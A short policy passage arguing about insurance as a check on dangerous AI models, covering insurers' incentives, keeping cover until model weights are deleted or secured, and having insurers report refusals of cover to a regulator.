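Even a well-informed insurer might not refuse to cover a dangerous model soon enough. Suppose it charges $200 million a year for a $2 billion policy. Leaving aside expenses and the cost of capital, it loses money on average only if the chance of a full payout exceeds 10% a year. If the model might do $1 trillion of damage, everyone else would want it stopped at a much lower risk than that. Fear of bankruptcy might make the insurer more cautious, but a government backstop would reduce that fear.

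Stopping an AI project does not remove the danger, because someone could still steal the model's weights. San Onofre Unit 1, a Californian reactor that closed in 1992, still belongs to the nuclear insurance pool. An AI mandate could similarly require a developer to keep its cover until it had deleted or secured the weights, even if it could no longer sell the model.

An AI insurer that refuses to cover a model could have a duty to report the refusal, and the finding behind it, to a regulator. Car insurers in New York must similarly tell the motor vehicle department when a driver's cover ends, and the department can suspend the car's registration. With the AI insurer's report, the regulator could stop a model that the insurer would have been willing to cover at a higher price.
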